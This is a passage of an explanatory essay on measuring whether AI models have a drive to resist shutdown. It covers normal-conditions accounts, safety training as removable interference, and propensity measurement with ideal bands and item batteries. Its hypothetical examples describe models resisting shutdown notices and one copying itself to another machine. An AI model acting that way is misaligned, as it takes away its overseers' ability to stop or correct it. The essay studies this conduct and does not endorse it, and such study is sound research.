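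Some tests remove these conditions on purpose. Migliarini and colleagues designed their replacement scenarios to isolate self-preservation from confounding features of the environment. That makes sense for detecting a bias in a model's own favour, but a convergent drive depends on what is at stake in the environment. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a very small model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The study cautions that choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive. Choosing STOP is similarly weak evidence that a model would give up real work.

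An order to reach a goal at any cost causes the opposite problem. The goal itself can come from a prompt, since a convergent drive should serve almost any goal. But "at any cost" also instructs the model to put the goal above the operator's wishes, so a model that resists the operator may only be following the order.

Suppose a model with an unmasked drive and a model without one would resist at these invented rates:

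| Situation when the notice arrives | With the drive | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No unfinished work | 1% | 1% |
| Unfinished project, with the tools to avoid shutdown | 40% | 2% |
| The same, with an order to finish at any cost | 90% | 75% |

A researcher who starts out 50% confident that the model has a drive learns nothing from the first situation, whatever the model does. If the model resists, her confidence rises to 95% in the second situation but only to 55% in the third. If it complies, her confidence falls to 38% in the second and to 29% in the third, because a model that stops despite an extreme order has passed a harder test. Tests with extreme orders are therefore still useful, but mainly when the model complies.

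The office tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues are closer to the second situation, because the models had a goal, an obstacle and a usable shortcut but were not told to succeed at any cost.

### What is normal for a retrained model?

Suppose the developer now sells the model that used to resist shutdown. Most users ask it short questions, and a few companies give it projects that last for days. The developer has also published a specification that requires the model to accept shutdown. The accounts of normality that philosophers tested on fragile glasses differ on which conditions are normal for this model.

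If normal conditions are those of usual deployment, whether the model has a drive to resist depends on what it would do if a notice came during a short chat. It would comply, but it would have done so even before its safety training, because it had nothing to lose there. On this account, the model that copied itself to another machine never had a drive to resist, and it could have gained one merely because more companies bought it for long projects.

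On Millikan's account, the normal conditions for an AI model's trait would presumably be those of the training that reinforced it. Resistance to interruption may have helped the model finish long projects and earn rewards, in which case long projects are the normal conditions for resistance, and the later safety training is interference. This holds only if something threatened to interrupt the model during that earlier training. If nothing did, the resistance was a by-product of learning to finish work, and the account sets no normal conditions for it, just as it sets none for the breaking of a glass. Safety training also reinforced the model's compliance, so for compliance, the conditions of safety training are normal and any remaining resistance is interference.

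Under the developer's specification, safety training is normal and resistance is a malfunction. This reflects what the developer wants, but it is a poor guide to what the model is disposed to do, because labeling resistance a malfunction doesn't remove a disposition to resist.

The right conditions depend on the assessor's purpose. A company that rents the model through the developer's servers wants to know how it behaves with its safety training in place. A regulator deciding whether the developer may publish the parameters needs to know what happens when strangers retrain the model, so she may treat the safety training like packing that anyone can remove.

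| Source of the normal conditions | Drive before safety training? | Drive after it? | Safety training is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deployment | No | No | Normal |
| Training that shaped the resistance | Yes, if resistance earned rewards | Yes, if the mechanism survives | Interference |
| Developer's specification | Yes | No | Normal |
| Company renting the model | Yes | No | Normal |
| Regulator considering publication | Yes | Yes, if the mechanism survives | Interference |

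Calling safety training a condition is a little odd, since it changes the model itself and not its surroundings. If we could ignore anything inside a model that keeps it safe, almost any model would have a drive, just as a steel cup would count as fragile if we ignored whatever keeps it from breaking. The regulator's view is more reasonable if a small change would let an old mechanism work again than if someone would have to rebuild it. She therefore needs to know what the safety training did, which she can't learn from a definition of "normal".

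### Varying the conditions

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, offer a way to avoid picking one set of conditions. Researchers should keep the system fixed, vary the conditions that they think matter, and record how the probability of the behaviour changes:

$$p(v\mid \pi,\theta)$$

Here *v* is the behaviour, *π* is the conditions and *θ* is the system's own properties. They call the disposition a *capability* if the probability varies with the behaviour's difficulty, and a *propensity* if it varies with the incentives. For shutdown, the value of the unfinished work is an incentive, and the security of the other machines is a difficulty. Recognising the threat seems to be both, since it takes understanding and also gives the model its reason to act.

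They insist that researchers measure the conditions independently of the system's behavior. Otherwise "a strong incentive" would just mean one the system responds to, which is the same circularity that was a problem for normal-conditions clauses.

When a behaviour is too dangerous to provoke, Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing safer tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. A researcher could see how far the retrained model goes to get round an expired licence or a full disk as its project becomes more valuable. If the trend predicts that the model would resist a shutdown notice, but it complies, something about shutdown notices must make a difference. Safety training may have produced a mask, or the model may care more about an operator's decision than about a full disk.

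### The ideal band

In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) developed a method for measuring propensities. They start from the observation that higher capability never makes success less likely, whereas a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, a model is too compliant with shutdown if it abandons a hospital's records because a stranger sent it a forged shutdown notice.

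They give each test item an *ideal band*, the range of levels at which a model would probably choose correctly. If the band runs from *l* to *u* and the model's level is *θ*, its chance of success is:

$$P=\frac{\sigma(k(\theta-l))\;\sigma(k(u-\theta))}{\sigma(kr)^2},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The first factor in the numerator is close to 0 when *θ* is far below the band, and the second is close to 0 when *θ* is far above it. The number *r* is half the band's width. Dividing by $\sigma(kr)^2$ makes success certain at the midpoint. Narrower bands have sharper edges because the steepness at the edges is $k=a+e^{1/r}-1$, where *a* is a base steepness that the researchers choose.

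One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the correct choice is the second. On a scale where positive numbers mean avoiding risk, the band runs from −3 to 1. A slightly too cautious model takes the $10, while only a reckless one goes for the $500. With *a* set to 1, *r* is 2 and *k* is about 1.65, which gives:

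| Model's level | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 17% | 54% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% |

GPT-4.1 assigned items to bands based on written descriptions of each level. To measure a model, the researchers gave it about 350 items from different bands and calculated which level best explained its right and wrong answers. They did this for risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and the tendency to give opinions on subjects one knows nothing about.

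They tested twelve models, each with seven *system prompts* (instructions that come before the user's question) and with none. The prompts asked for levels from −3 to +3. For risk, the two extremes were an absolute preference for the maximum possible gain and an absolute preference for certainty. In most cases the measured level had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the level the prompt asked for.

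Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help predict behaviour on other tasks. They trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right, first from 18 ratings of each question's demands on ability, then from those ratings plus the question's propensity bands. They scored the classifier by how often it ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing would score 50%. When they trained it on five of six existing benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, adding the bands improved the score by 1.9 percentage points on average, with gains for ten of the twelve models. When the classifier had already trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the improvement was 0.15 points, which could easily be chance.

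This is a small gain and only indirect evidence that propensities carry over between tasks. The classifier used the questions' bands, not the levels the researchers had measured for the models.

### A larger battery

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to 8,376 items covering 28 propensities, most of them taken from human psychology. One group, called "survival", contains risk aversion and the preference for immediate rewards, but nothing about avoiding shutdown. The propensity closest to a convergent drive is probably the "need for power", a tendency to seek personal impact or control, which has 216 items.

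GPT-4o wrote each item to fit an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then judged the item's band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the items, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%. Exact agreement fell below 9% when the intended band stopped at 0. Those items have to separate a mild bias from none, so a researcher looking for a slight tendency would need them most. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise checks only internal consistency, and report no scores for any AI system.

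Their scale for cooperativeness also relies on a normal-conditions clause. It defines a band by what a decision-maker would do if it had no *other* biases or limitations that affected the choice. A similar scale for resisting shutdown would set aside the effects of safety training only if it counted them as another bias. The items are multiple-choice questions about imagined situations, so the model never has the means to act. The researchers recommend studying systems that can act over many steps.

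### Whose propensity is it?

If a prompt tells a model to avoid risk and it does, the caution may seem to come from the prompt rather than the model. One way to check is to remove the system prompt, but having no system prompt is just another condition, and an unusual one for a commercial product.

Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, shows how much this can matter. With no system prompt, it scored −2.79, which is strongly risk-seeking. It scored 1.33 when prompted to have no systematic preference, and only −0.27 when prompted to seek the maximum possible gain. The correlation between prompts and scores was still 0.95 because it excludes the unprompted score. The two prompted scores also explained very little of the model's answers, so none of these numbers is a convincing measure of its own attitude to risk.

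Perhaps a model's own propensities are those that prompts can't shift, though a low correlation doesn't necessarily show that a trait is one of them. The correlation for extraversion in a Nemotron model was only 0.12, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe as resistance to the prompts. But the prompt for extreme introversion gave it a score of 2.74, close to the extraverted end, so the prompt seems to have backfired rather than left the trait unchanged.

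Choi's treatment of the packed glass suggests a better answer. A model can be disposed to avoid risk when told to and to seek it when given no instruction, and both dispositions are its own. But if a model resists shutdown only when told to resist no matter what, it is showing a readiness to follow orders. A convergent drive is a better explanation if the model resists whenever it has unfinished work, under many prompts with no mention of shutdown.

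A single score hides this difference. Suppose one model resists 10% of notices whatever it is doing, while another resists every notice during projects longer than a week and none at other times. If 10% of the test's notices arrive during such projects, both models score 10%. Voudouris and colleagues compare such scores to measuring the temperature of tea by the percentage of eight makeshift indicators that react, such as a piece of chocolate that may melt or a hand that may flinch. If five react, the tea's temperature is recorded as "62.5%".

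A score can also look more exact than it is. GPT-4o's unprompted risk aversion was −1.34, with a standard error of only 0.02. But the score's fit was −0.03 on the researchers' measure, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that the score explains nothing.

### Does the causal basis fix the conditions?

Some philosophers and researchers would conclude that the right conditions depend on context. Voudouris and colleagues hold that researchers define dispositions relative to the conditions that affect the behaviour, and that no choice of which system to measure is correct for every purpose. On this view, the company and the regulator can disagree about whether the model has a drive without either being wrong. They could still agree on how the model's chance of resisting varies with the conditions, since that doesn't depend on who is asking.

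But Voudouris and colleagues also say that a disposition needs a causal basis, even though researchers can measure the disposition without knowing the mechanism. With this method, they can't distinguish a perfectly blocked drive from an absent one unless they extrapolate from other tasks.

Someone whose view is closer to Lewis's could start with the mechanism, the drive's causal basis, and use it to determine the conditions. Suppose researchers find that the old resistance came from a part of the network that becomes active whenever a project is likely to finish late. The right stimulus is then anything that threatens a delay, and a shutdown notice counts only if it would cause one. The causal basis can correct the conditions we derived from the theory, and it doesn't depend on what most customers do or what the specification requires.

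Even finding the mechanism wouldn't show that the model has a drive to avoid shutdown rather than a drive to finish on time. The same part of the network might also cause the model to work through the night and repeatedly ask its user for missing files, in which case it would be the causal basis of all these tendencies. Researchers would have to test the two drives separately, for example by announcing a shutdown that wouldn't delay the work.
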